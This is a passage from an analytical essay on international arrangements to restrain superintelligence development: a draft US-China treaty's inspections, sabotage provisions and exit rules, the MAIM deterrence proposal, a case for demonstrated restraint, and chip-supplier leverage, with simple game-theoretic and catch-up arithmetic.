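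But Scher and colleagues require consensus in the council for these inspections. As long as the council has only two members, China and the United States, each could block inspections on its own territory. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors, and it need not accept more than 20 inspections a year. This gives a violator much the same protection as the veto does at the UN. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the two countries run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the agreement's technical body learns, and by forbidding them to hide things from each other's satellites.

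If the council does find a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order a country to give up chips or call for sanctions. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may also take "Protective Actions" without the council's permission. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and are supposed to be a last resort. The attacker has to explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

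Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the 2025 air strikes on Iran as precedents. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate might hold if the United States bombed a data centre in a small country, but it's hard to believe that China would honour it if the data centre were outside Shanghai. International law would offer little support for such a strike either, because the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would not regard training a model as an armed attack.

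A government that wanted to damage its rival's AI industry could also use the provision as an excuse, claiming to have secret evidence. The council reviewing the attack would include the attacker. Scher and colleagues answer that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty allows, so it is better to write down when they may do it. That is a fair reason to be explicit, but it implies that each great power would ultimately have to enforce the agreement by itself.

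The rules on leaving have a similar weakness. A country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips when it leaves. A great power leaving to build superintelligence would have good reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues admit that effective barriers to leaving are hard to create, and mention that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT.

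They suggest some stronger options that the draft doesn't include. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. The licences would work rather like snapback in the Iran deal, because the penalty would take effect unless someone acted to prevent it. But this time a great power could be the target, so neither country is likely to accept them. China would have to trust the United States not to let the licences lapse during a crisis over Taiwan, when it would most want its chips to work.

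### The threat of sabotage

Some people think the great powers will restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In Hatz's summary, each side's AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack, and this could deter either from trying to dominate the other with superintelligence.

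A government that saw its rival attempt this could start by spying and covertly interfering with training runs. If that failed, it could attack power supplies or cooling systems, and eventually the data centres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers are already in this position, and recommend making it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

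MAIM has an advantage over a treaty because it needs no consensus or on-site inspectors. But each government has to notice its rival's project in time. A new data centre is hard to hide, but a better training method might not be visible from outside. Sabotage might also only delay a project, especially if its developers had copied the model elsewhere.

The larger difficulty is the risk of war between nuclear powers. In the earlier example, being left behind was worth −10 and racing was worth 1. Suppose sabotage would certainly stop the rival's advance and return both sides to a race, but might start a war worth −1,000. Sabotage is then better than waiting only if the chance of war is below about 1 per cent. If being left behind is worth −100 instead, a government would accept a 10 per cent chance of war. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable from the governments most afraid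 of falling behind, but they are also the most likely to carry it out by mistake.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that superintelligence would bring the kind of dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent. Dominance would require a country to be able to survive its rivals' nuclear retaliation without disastrous losses, and would also require many technical conditions to hold. They add that a rival might attack anyway if it wrongly believed that dominance was close. Scholars disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

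Their alternative is for the United States to show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. Public promises would help a little, but a government that expected to win everything might not care about its reputation, and a later president might not share the intentions of the one who promised. Patell and Guest accept that this could never fully reassure a rival certain of American dominance and hostility. A less certain rival might need only modest reassurance to decide against an attack. Such restraint would make sabotage less tempting, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building the technology.

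### Could chip-making countries restrain a great power?

With AI, some weaker states could in principle deny technology to great powers, the reverse of what happened in Syria and Iran. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. Neither the United States nor China could easily replace all of these suppliers.

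So far they have used this power only against China. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019, and Japan added its own controls in 2023, in both cases after American pressure. Using this power against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines contain a light source made in California, and chip designers everywhere rely on American software. Japan and South Korea host American troops, the Netherlands depends on NATO, and Taiwan needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

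China can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and within two months the Dutch had suspended their order. Nexperia's chips are cheap and old-fashioned, so this dispute was much smaller than one over cutting off AI chips would be.

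Stopping supplies after a breach would also achieve little, because the violator would keep the chips it already had. In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and gets no help from the leader's ideas. It has more chips than the leader had when doing the same work, so it can catch up in 5.1 months with no new ones. If its stock keeps growing at the usual rate, it needs 4.4 months. Cutting off every new chip on the first day of the breach would therefore delay the violator by less than three weeks.

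The suppliers could do far more by limiting chips before anyone cheats. After a two-year pause in which both countries kept adding chips, the same follower could catch up in 1.2 months. If neither had received new chips since the pause began, catching up would still take 5.1 months. That is too short in Gan's main example, where the two sides need it to take at least 6.9 months. But if monitoring cost half as much, they would need only about 3.5 months. By the same arithmetic, the pause would then last about five months if chip stocks kept growing, or as long as the suppliers kept withholding new chips.

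This would make the suppliers useful to two great powers that both wanted a pause, since neither would have to rely on the other's promise to stop buying chips. Daley likewise expects any real agreement to depend on other countries that host chips and computing services. But the suppliers would give up their best customers, so the great powers would probably have to compensate them. The suppliers may also not have this leverage for long. TSMC is building factories in Arizona at the American government's urging, and China is spending heavily to make its own chips and the machines that print them.
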